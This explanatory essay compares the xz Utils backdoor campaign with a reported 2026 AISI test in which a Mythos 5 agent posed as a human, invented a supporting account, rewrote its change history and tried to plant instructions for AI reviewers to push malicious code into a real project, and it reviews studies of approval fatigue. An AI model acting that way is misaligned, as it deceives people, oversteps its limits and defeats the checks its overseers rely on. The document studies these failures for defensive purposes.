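The board judged organisations "especially resilient" if they used apps or physical tokens as a second proof of identity, or quickly detected suspicious account activity. It based this on interviews, written responses and public sources, and did not measure how much each defence reduced the risk. Organisations with better login systems probably also have larger security budgets and more experienced staff, which could also make them more resilient. The type of app matters too, because one that only asks the user to tap "approve" is open to repeated requests like those that worked at Uber.

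Lapsus$ used its access to a US telephone company to try to take over mobile accounts belonging to FBI and Department of Defense staff, but extra protections on those accounts stopped it. The evidence comes from the attackers' private chats, which a journalist had seen. It suggests that a safeguard on the account itself can hold even after an attacker has got past the company's employees.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) cites attacks in September 2023 as confirmation that the board's recommendations were timely. The attacks show that the problem had continued, but they are not evidence that the recommendations work.

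Clorox had changed its help-desk procedure seven months before the intrusion. If its allegations are true, the new procedure failed because staff could reset credentials without following it. A system that blocks a reset until the caller has passed the check, and that sends the emails automatically, would not depend on a worker remembering the rule or resisting an impatient caller. Companies need such a system even if they adopt stronger logins, because employees will still lose their phones and security keys, and someone must be able to restore their access. The intruder at Clorox got past the second proof of identity by requesting this kind of reset.

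## Pressing a software maintainer to accept code

Two campaigns to get malicious code into open-source projects put pressure on the maintainer, the person who decides which changes a project accepts. The attacker who put a backdoor, a concealed way in for an intruder, into the compression tool xz Utils spent more than two years gaining the project's trust, whereas the Clorox intruder needed only a few phone calls. The xz Utils maintainer came to share his authority with the attacker. In July 2026, an AI agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into another project, but the maintainer refused it.

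### How a helper took over xz Utils

Most Linux systems include xz Utils, which the Finnish programmer Lasse Collin had maintained without pay for well over a decade. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs from public records how an account called Jia Tan became a co-maintainer of the project. Nobody has established who ran the account.

| Date | What happened | How it looked at the time |
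|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Tan sends a first small patch to the mailing list | A volunteer helping out |
| April to June 2022 | Other accounts complain about delays and call for a new maintainer | Impatient users |
| June 2022 | Collin calls Tan practically a co-maintainer | Relief for an overworked man |
| By December 2022 | Tan can add code directly | An ordinary promotion |
| March 2023 | Tan publishes a release and starts receiving bug reports from an outside testing service | Sharing the chores |
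| July 2023 | Tan asks that service to switch off a feature when it tests xz | A fix for a technical conflict |
| February 2024 | Tan publishes a version containing the backdoor | A routine release |
| March 2024 | Tan and other accounts urge Linux distributions to adopt the new version | Users who want an update |

In spring 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar complained that one of Tan's patches was still waiting, and later wrote that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether Collin still maintained a sister project. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand one of the projects to someone else. Many people who have studied the case believe the attacker invented both accounts, because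 they left almost no other trace online, but nobody has proved it.

Tan didn't have to ask for control, at least in public, because other people demanded a new maintainer and Tan was the one doing the work. Collin had too much to do and one reliable helper, so sharing the job was sensible given what he knew.

The July 2023 request is the clearest small enabling action in the campaign. Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for faults in open-source programs by feeding them large amounts of malformed data, to build xz without a feature that the backdoor later relied on. The feature lets a program choose between versions of a function as it starts up. Tan said it conflicted with the testing tools, which was a known problem, and Google's staff accepted the change.

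The testers would probably not have caught the backdoor anyway, because it was designed to go only into certain packaged versions of xz. Cox thinks the request could have been harmless on its own. But nothing about it would have exposed the attacker, since the stated reason was technically sound and the request really did come from an xz maintainer.

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer outside the project, found the backdoor that the maintainer and Google's testers had missed. He was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He looked for the cause and published a warning on 29 March. By then the new version had reached test editions of several Linux distributions but few of the stable editions that most servers run.

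### A hired worker and a picture puzzle

A year before Freund's discovery, OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model had deceived a person into helping it past a safeguard. The Alignment Research Center was testing what the model could do before its release. One task required the model to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for the solution.

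The worker asked, half joking, whether the requester was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

A researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and acted as GPT-4's web browser, carrying out its commands on web pages and describing the results. The model wrote the lie itself, but people often retell this story as though it had planned and carried out the whole scheme. A single episode with so much human help shows that the model could produce a convincing excuse when it needed one. It doesn't show how often the model would do so, or whether it could have found and hired a worker alone.

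The worker's suspicion was right, but the only person the worker could ask was the requester, who had every reason to lie. Operators are in the same position when they can find out whether an unusual request is safe only by asking an agent.

### The test that reached real people

In the 2026 incident, nobody suggested that the AI agent approach a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two such networks. It had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

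On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a testing system. They shut down the runs within an hour and reviewed all 122. The institute found that agents in ten of the runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
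| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against treating the counts of 17 and 2 as rates, because most of the actions came from one agent and the models may not have faced the same conditions. Counting runs instead of actions removes part of the problem. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty if the runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

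In some runs, the instructions wrongly said that the route AISI had intended was off limits, which made an honest solution very difficult or impossible. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with the faulty instructions. It therefore often didn't treat the stated limits as binding. Agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

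### Thirty-four hours of pressure

The most serious case began after one Mythos 5 agent had tried permitted methods and failed. It wrongly concluded that a machine in the test network downloaded software from a certain public project. The agent reasoned that if the project's maintainer accepted malicious code, the code would reach that machine. The project had no connection with the test, so success would have endangered everyone who installed the software without bringing the agent any closer to its goal.

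The agent researched two developers and used their past activity to estimate when its target would be online. It then proposed a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code, and emailed the maintainers posing as a human user. A developer from outside the project used an isolated environment to run code the agent had uploaded, and warned publicly that it was malicious.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair." It called the problem an honest mistake, rewrote the record of its change to remove the evidence, and tried to put malicious code back in. According to The Hacker News, it went through three versions of the malicious code, replacing each after someone caught it. The agent also used a second account, posing as a user of the software, to say that it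 had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and then thanked that account from the first one.

The maintainer closed the proposal without accepting it. The agent kept trying until it reached the test's limit on how much text it could process. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. We don't know whether this maintainer would have spotted the code without the outsider's warning.

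### Why an invented supporter helps

The two campaigns used false identities differently. The accounts in the xz campaign mostly complained that Collin was slow, which made it look as if users wanted Tan promoted, while the agent's second account vouched for the code itself.

An endorsement like that makes a check look stronger than it is. If a competent reviewer misses a well-hidden flaw 30% of the time, two people reviewing the code independently will both miss it only 9% of the time. If the code's author controls one of the two reviewers, the chance goes back up to 30%, although anyone reading the discussion still sees two approvals.

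Nobody has measured how much the invented supporters contributed to Tan's promotion at xz. Collin was already overloaded and might have promoted Tan without any complaints. Pressure seems to achieve less when the people applying it have done little work on the project. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported receiving a series of similar emails under different names, urging it to update one of its projects and appoint the senders as maintainers. The senders had done little work on the project, and the foundation gave none of them privileged access.

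Open dissent may matter more than extra encouragement, as it did in Milgram's experiments. In the 2026 case, one outsider's warning gave the maintainer a reason to distrust both the author and the endorsement. Nobody publicly challenged Tan's promotion in 2022, when xz did not yet contain any malicious code for anyone to find.

Agents could also produce misleading endorsements by manipulating an AI reviewer instead of inventing people. Many organisations have one AI system review another's code. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight other Mythos 5 runs and found that in five of them the agent expected an AI reviewer and tried to plant instructions for it. When a review tool approves a change, the operator needs to know whether the agent could have influenced that tool.

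### Did the agent think the people were real?

AISI's first report left open how far the agent understood that it was acting on real people. The agent's reasoning referred to its targets as "personas", as though the test's designers had invented them. If it sincerely believed this, the incident would be partly a mistake about its surroundings. Anthropic's first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), said a broader conversation was needed about how to evaluate agents safely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October after the company had studied the transcripts, called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

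*Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the attack from different points in the transcript, without real internet access. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers had edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript was edited to show that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model develops a kind of "momentum".

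AISI published its own analysis the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers stopped the transcript just before the agent submitted its malicious code and edited the summary it was working from. They added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only made preparations. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

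Anthropic and AISI intervened at different stages, so the drop to 13% in Anthropic's early replays does not necessarily conflict with AISI's result. AISI's agent was already committed to its plan, and it behaved much like the agent in Anthropic's later replays. Another difference is that Anthropic edited the model's own reasoning, while AISI edited the information the model saw. Neither team tested an ordinary message from an operator, but it would be unwise to assume that an objection halfway through a task will change what an agent does.

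The belief that the maintainer was simulated also rested on poor reasoning. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files. It also argued that no legitimate test would require attacking a stranger, so the person must be part of the test. That argument assumes the attack was the intended solution. Every such error that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

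They call this motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task, but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect. The more useful finding for an operator is that six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. Their answers and actions differed less when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. An agent may therefore describe a plan's dangers accurately and still carry it out.

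### Why newer models behaved better

In Anthropic's replays, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says the newer models may have behaved well because they recognised a test. If so, these results give less reason to trust newer agents in real work.

AISI's evidence comes from 100 invented scenarios like the original one, in which another AI model simulated the outside world. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

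| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Only Anthropic's models improved. Among OpenAI's, the rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% with each newer model in the table. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports this increase. Models can also score 0% for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

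A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort these figures in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no one to get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tools were returning invented results, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. A model that suspects someone is testing its conduct may hold back, which would make it look safer than it is.

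Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. That supports AISI's caution, but doesn't show that suspecting a test made the newer models behave better. Training a model to think harder about the consequences of its actions might also make it think harder about why it has been put in a particular situation. Comparing the newer models' runs with and without written suspicions wouldn't settle the question, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly a test of alignment 45% of the time.

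Both organisations have a stake in the explanation, since Anthropic sells the newer models and AISI designed the test that went wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues say AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an outside review, which would help, but METR doesn't seem to have published one by early December 2026. Anthropic explicitly left this incident out of its September assessment of four others.

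AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Those changes would reduce the harm an agent could do even if nobody resolves the dispute about newer models.

### What separated Tan from the agent

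The two campaigns differed in too many ways to tell which difference decided the outcome. The most obvious difference is time. Tan's first patch came 29 months before Freund's warning, a period about 600 times as long as the agent's whole effort. Tan used that time to do real work, and by the time the malicious code appeared, the person who might have questioned it regarded Tan as a colleague. The agent offered one bug fix from a new account and hid the malicious code in the same proposal.

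Tan obtained a role that made it possible to add code without Collin approving each change, while the agent needed approval for a particular piece of code, which the maintainer and everyone else could inspect. Standing permissions for AI agents carry the same risk as Tan's promotion, because the operator judges the agent's character once and then sees fewer of its individual actions.

The agent also responded clumsily to suspicion. When the outsider objected, it argued, tried again and produced a supporter at a conveniently timed moment, whereas a patient attacker might have apologised and left. Its persistence, which AISI treats as a cause of the incident, probably made the maintainer's decision easier. A more capable agent might show more restraint, so this failure is weak evidence about what later models could achieve.

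Publicity may have helped the maintainer too. By 2026 many open-source developers knew about the xz backdoor, and AISI lists caution about AI-generated code as one of the things that prevented worse outcomes. The maintainer of a small project in 2021 had less reason to question a polite stranger's motives.

We should also be careful about calling one method a success and the other a failure. People know about the xz backdoor because Freund noticed a half-second delay. As with the help-desk intrusions, the comparison leaves out unnoticed successes and unreported refusals.

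### From a stranger's code to a familiar tool's request

A maintainer can safely ignore code from a stranger because the program continues to work without it, so the stranger has to persuade the maintainer to act. An operator who refuses a coding agent can delay their own work, and the agent starts with much of the trust that Tan spent months earning.

Anyone can see what happens on a public project, so an outsider with no official role was able to test the agent's code without an invitation. Most approval prompts appear on one person's screen, so nobody else can object unless the operator arranges for them to see the request.

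In these respects, an operator looks more like Collin in 2022 than like the maintainer in 2026. Like Collin, the operator has too much to do and a helper who keeps producing good work. That record makes incompetence less likely, but it is much weaker evidence about hidden aims, because a patient attacker would take care to produce the same record.

Most contributors who offer help do so in good faith, and xz might have decayed if Collin had refused all assistance. Similarly, an agent that asks for wider access usually needs it for the task, so the comparison with Jia Tan shouldn't lead operators to suspect every useful agent. Operators can also do things Collin couldn't, such as withdrawing an agent's permissions immediately, limiting them to one task, or examining a complete log of its commands.

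That log is useful only if the agent can't alter it. In July 2026 the agent rewrote the history of its own proposal after someone challenged it. Luckily for the maintainer, an outsider had already seen the original. An operator who relies on an agent's account of what it changed may not have anyone else who saw the earlier version.

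## Approving commands proposed by a coding agent

Unlike the maintainer in July 2026, people who answer a coding agent's approval prompts usually have no outsider to warn them. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how often they refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

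Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The 95% confidence interval is 11.6% to 15.8%, so chance adds little doubt about this figure. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic was promoting blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 137 of the 143 that testers refused.

The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but fatigue during the session explains few of the approvals. If all the testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and about 870 would still have approved it. Most of those 870 may have already formed a habit of approving commands in earlier work, or may not have understood what the command did.

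The fall may also overstate how much each person tired. Anthropic doesn't say how the timing of the dangerous command was chosen. If it came after a similar amount of time for everyone, testers who click quickly would have answered more prompts by then, so the group that had answered 50 or more would contain more of the careless testers.

### What careful reading costs the user

A high approval rate alone can't show that users approve commands by reflex. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and sees this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. They may well do so, but a perfect reviewer could approve an even larger share. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time, and a reviewer who refused only the dangerous command would also approve 99.9% of prompts.

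Two other studies give a rough idea of how long careful reading takes. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research, describes an experiment in which people went from spending about 15 seconds on a repeated message to spending 2 within three exposures. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers with the most helpful of four displays took a median of 33 seconds per request and refused 76% of the unsafe requests and 14% of the harmless ones.

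The table combines these figures with Anthropic's for a user who answers 1,000 prompts, one of them dangerous.

| | Clicks through | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Time per prompt | 2 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Time for 1,000 prompts | 33 minutes | 9 hours 10 minutes |
| Chance of refusing the dangerous command | 14% | 76% |
| Harmless commands refused | about 30 | about 140 |

Careful reading takes about 8.6 extra hours and raises the chance of stopping the dangerous command by 62 percentage points, or roughly 14 hours of reading for each additional dangerous command stopped. If the damage from a typical dangerous command would take an afternoon to repair, the user saves time by approving commands without reading them carefully. If the command would wipe a customer database, it is worth spending 14 hours to stop it. However, the user has to read a command to know how much damage it could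 do.

The user also spends the time reading commands, while much of the damage from a bad one may fall on an employer or its customers. And users wrongly learn that careful reading is unnecessary, as help desk staff can, because they find nothing wrong in 999 of the 1,000 commands they read carefully.

The real figure is probably higher than 14 hours, because half the requests Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw were unsafe, and people are worse at spotting rare threats than common ones. In an email experiment where each participant handled 300 messages, attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%. A reader is unlikely to keep catching 76% of threats that appear once in 1,000 prompts.

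### How people grow used to warnings

Attention to warnings can fade even when people know what to look for. In a three-week experiment, 102 students chose apps for their own phones from an online store. They had first passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as letting an app charge purchases to their credit card. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day, and over a third included a forbidden permission. At the start, the students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission, but by the end they rejected only 64%.

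Changing the look of the warning slowed the decline. Rejections fell to 76% among students whose warnings kept changing, and to 55% among those who always saw the same design. Attention also recovered somewhat after a day without warnings, so an operator who has stopped reading by late afternoon may pay more attention the next morning.

The students started far above the testers' 17%, probably in part because they had a short list of things to refuse. An operator facing an unfamiliar command has to work out what it does and then decide whether that is acceptable.

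A visible failure can make users pay attention again, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and the programmers fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

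In other tasks, a failed check exposed the agent's mistake. The programmers fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a failure followed by one correct piece of work. The second group is very small, but the result suggests that a single success can restore misplaced trust.

Records of real work show a slower change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed code changes to public projects over seven months. Each person's earlier reviews ended in approval 30.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last.

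Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But this doesn't rule out an improvement in the agents' code, which would also raise approval for agents alone and give reviewers less to comment on.

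If each question uses up some of a person's attention, asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires, in which the safest policy is to refer fewer than all actions to the human. The reviewer's behavior is assumed, and nobody has yet tested the best referral rate on real reviewers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

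The same document describes an Anthropic finding that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be replacing a check before each action with supervision of the whole job. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. Interrupting helps when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it comes too late for a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. Interrupting can also fail. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from a real inbox and didn't stop when told to.

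### Permissions that needed no persuasion

Many Claude Code users have arranged to see fewer prompts, or none. Anthropic's figures for June 2026 cover people who use the program from a command line:

| What users had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Written a standing permission for shell commands | 49.5% of active users |
| Switched prompts off at some point, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
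| Started with prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% had allowed every shell command, but another 43% had allowed all commands that run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python. Anthropic regards the two kinds of permission as practically equivalent, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. But the second kind looks narrow to someone who has just approved the agent's twentieth Python test. If both percentages refer to all active users, as their sum suggests, nearly everyone who granted a standing permission removed the safeguard almost completely.

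Standing permissions are small enabling actions. Granting one looks like tidying up, but every later command it covers then runs without anyone seeing it. The user loses the chance to refuse any of those commands, whereas approving a single bad command exposes them only to that command. The agent doesn't have to argue for the change, or even be trying to bring it about, because the prompt offers the option when the user is most tired of answering.

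The timing of the choice may matter a great deal. Yan's participants set 140 rules before the agent had asked them anything, and chose "allow" for only 10 of them. But they were also ordinary consumers deciding about money and private messages, which could explain the contrast with programmers. It would be worth testing whether people write narrower rules in advance than in the middle of a job.

Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because users may be tired or facing a deadline. Past approvals can also mislead an automated reviewer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its earlier post on auto mode, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented, sometimes because of an earlier approval of something similar.

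Anthropic's automated check ignores the broadest standing permissions while it is running, since they would let commands skip it. These permissions take effect again when the user switches to another mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent releases on every plan start interactive sessions with the check turned on, so users no longer usually start with the stream of prompts that the testers faced.

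Operators can still undo that safeguard. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of those actions has to leave the mode or run the command personally. The program also goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Those prompts deserve far more suspicion than one in 1,000, because they follow several actions that the check classified as risky. But a user in a hurry could easily see them as the check getting in the way.

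### How far the 13.6% applies

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that a command couldn't do much damage in an environment built for a study. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. If these conditions made the testers more willing to approve commands, people at work would refuse more often than the testers did.

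The choice of command has the opposite effect. The command was clearly dangerous, and people would probably refuse a small enabling action less often because it looks routine. We can't say which of the two differences has the larger effect.

The agent also gave no argument for the dangerous command. Nothing in its earlier work led up to the request, because the study had swapped only the text of the prompt. The 86% who approved the command therefore did so without being persuaded. A good explanation might have won over some of the other 14%, but it might also have drawn attention to a command that people would otherwise have approved without reading.

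We also don't know how often these testers refused ordinary commands. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers did the same, the danger raised the refusal rate by only about ten percentage points, and some of the 143 may have refused for reasons unrelated to safety.

It is unclear how well the testers could recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption of its chart. The difference may matter, because in Dissanayake and colleagues' study beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference in that study, which suggests that experience of approving an agent's work does not replace knowledge of the subject.

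Anthropic had an interest in a low figure because it published the study to justify replacing approval prompts with its own automated check, which lets agents run longer without stopping. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. But Anthropic's claim is about typical users. In the earlier post, it concedes that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In the August post, it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

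The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He calls for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting planted instructions, but not of the result for human reviewers. He would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which would make the outcome depend less on either kind of reviewer.

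Independent experiments have found much higher refusal rates, but in conditions where unsafe requests were common:

| Who decided | Share of requests that were unsafe or excessive | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan's participants, deciding every action | 39% | 60% |
| Players of Wauters's browser game | 34% | about 67% |

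The requests differed too much for a direct comparison. Yan's included a harmless phone call to an airport. The table is still consistent with people checking more carefully when they expect to find a problem. None of the three independent experiments hid a single dangerous request among many safe ones, so they neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's figure.

People describe their own habits more favorably. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, which allowed more than one answer, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some respondents may well read carefully, but feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control. Yan's participants felt equally in control under all three permission systems, including the one that stopped the fewest excessive requests.

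### Why people question plans more than commands

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They are evidently able to refuse an agent, so general deference to machines doesn't explain why they approve almost every command.

One likely reason is that people can understand a plan, because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to achieve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that plans and previews of changed files give users the most information, while the typical approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports of trouble partly to prompts that told the user too little. For example, a command to run a setup script looks ordinary, but approving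 it allows whatever the script contains.

Agents also ask users to approve plans less often than commands, and they ask before doing any work. A user who rejects a plan loses little and gets a better one, whereas refusing a command partway through may leave the job half finished.

The 39% isn't a reliable measure of vigilance, though, because users may also reject a plan that adds an unwanted feature, or reject it to give the agent more detail. Plans may also contain more mistakes than single commands. A fair comparison would require hiding the same dangerous step in a plan and in a command, then counting how many people notice it in each.

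If such a test favoured plans, it would support asking fewer and larger questions. Some agents already ask users to approve a plan instead of every step. But a user who likes the overall goal of a long plan may overlook a small enabling action within it. When users approve commands one at a time, each command may look harmless even though the sequence does something the user has forbidden, and the risk adds up over many requests.

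Hossain and colleagues give an example of such a sequence. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the final request reveals the problem.

The experiment tested four ways of presenting requests, with 20 people using each. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 33%. The fourth display contained the same facts as the third but summed up their combined effect in a short statement above the buttons. People using it approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

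The last improvement is uncertain because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Most of the benefit came from giving people more information, and the exact details of the action helped about as much as the instructions and log together. The extra information also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 39 with the log and 33 with the fourth display. People are unlikely to spend half a minute on each of 1,000 prompts, so a display like this makes more sense for the few requests that could do serious damage.

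The wording should come from somewhere other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues' display takes the details from a separate recorder, which doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own actions. Similarly, Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Operators usually lack this protection because they read the agent's reasons as they decide.

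Reminding people of what they said earlier might help too. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about examples of what an assistant might do. Among participants who wrote rules, the agent later made 56 requests to do something the person had said it should never do, and 24 were approved. A prompt that quoted the person's earlier answer would at least make the contradiction visible, although Yan didn't test one.

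## Testing whether a model can get people to act

Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command without anyone arguing for it, so that experiment can't show what a model gains by talking to people. Google DeepMind had already tested this in 2024 with the "Hidden Agenda" tasks, part of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* by Phuong and colleagues. In these tasks, a chatbot talked with participants while secretly trying to get them to click a link, send an email or run code.

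The tasks measured actions instead of opinions, and the callers at Twente had asked for one of the same actions. But clicking a link in an online study is weaker evidence of poor judgement than clicking the same link at work, because the participant has no employer's system to protect and breaks no workplace rule.

The success rate also needs a baseline. Suppose 40% of participants click a link after ten minutes of chat, but 35% would have clicked if the link had just appeared on the screen. The model's arguments then account for about one click in eight.

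### Opinions moved more than actions

DeepMind's later studies were large, but their tasks were further from an operator's work. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India consider a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In half of these conversations, the researchers instructed the model to argue for one side without deceiving anyone, and in the other half to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

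Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. The percentages for changing sides include only people who started on the other side.

| Outcome | Read cards | Model told to argue | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
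| Gave part of a bonus to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked extra money on their investments | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up part of a bonus to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the investment task, the manipulative model raised the share of people who switched funds by 30 percentage points, but the share who staked money by only 10. In the policy task, it raised the share who switched positions by 18 points and the share who signed a petition by 7, while the rise in donations could be due to chance. A test of opinions alone would therefore have overstated what people were ready to do.

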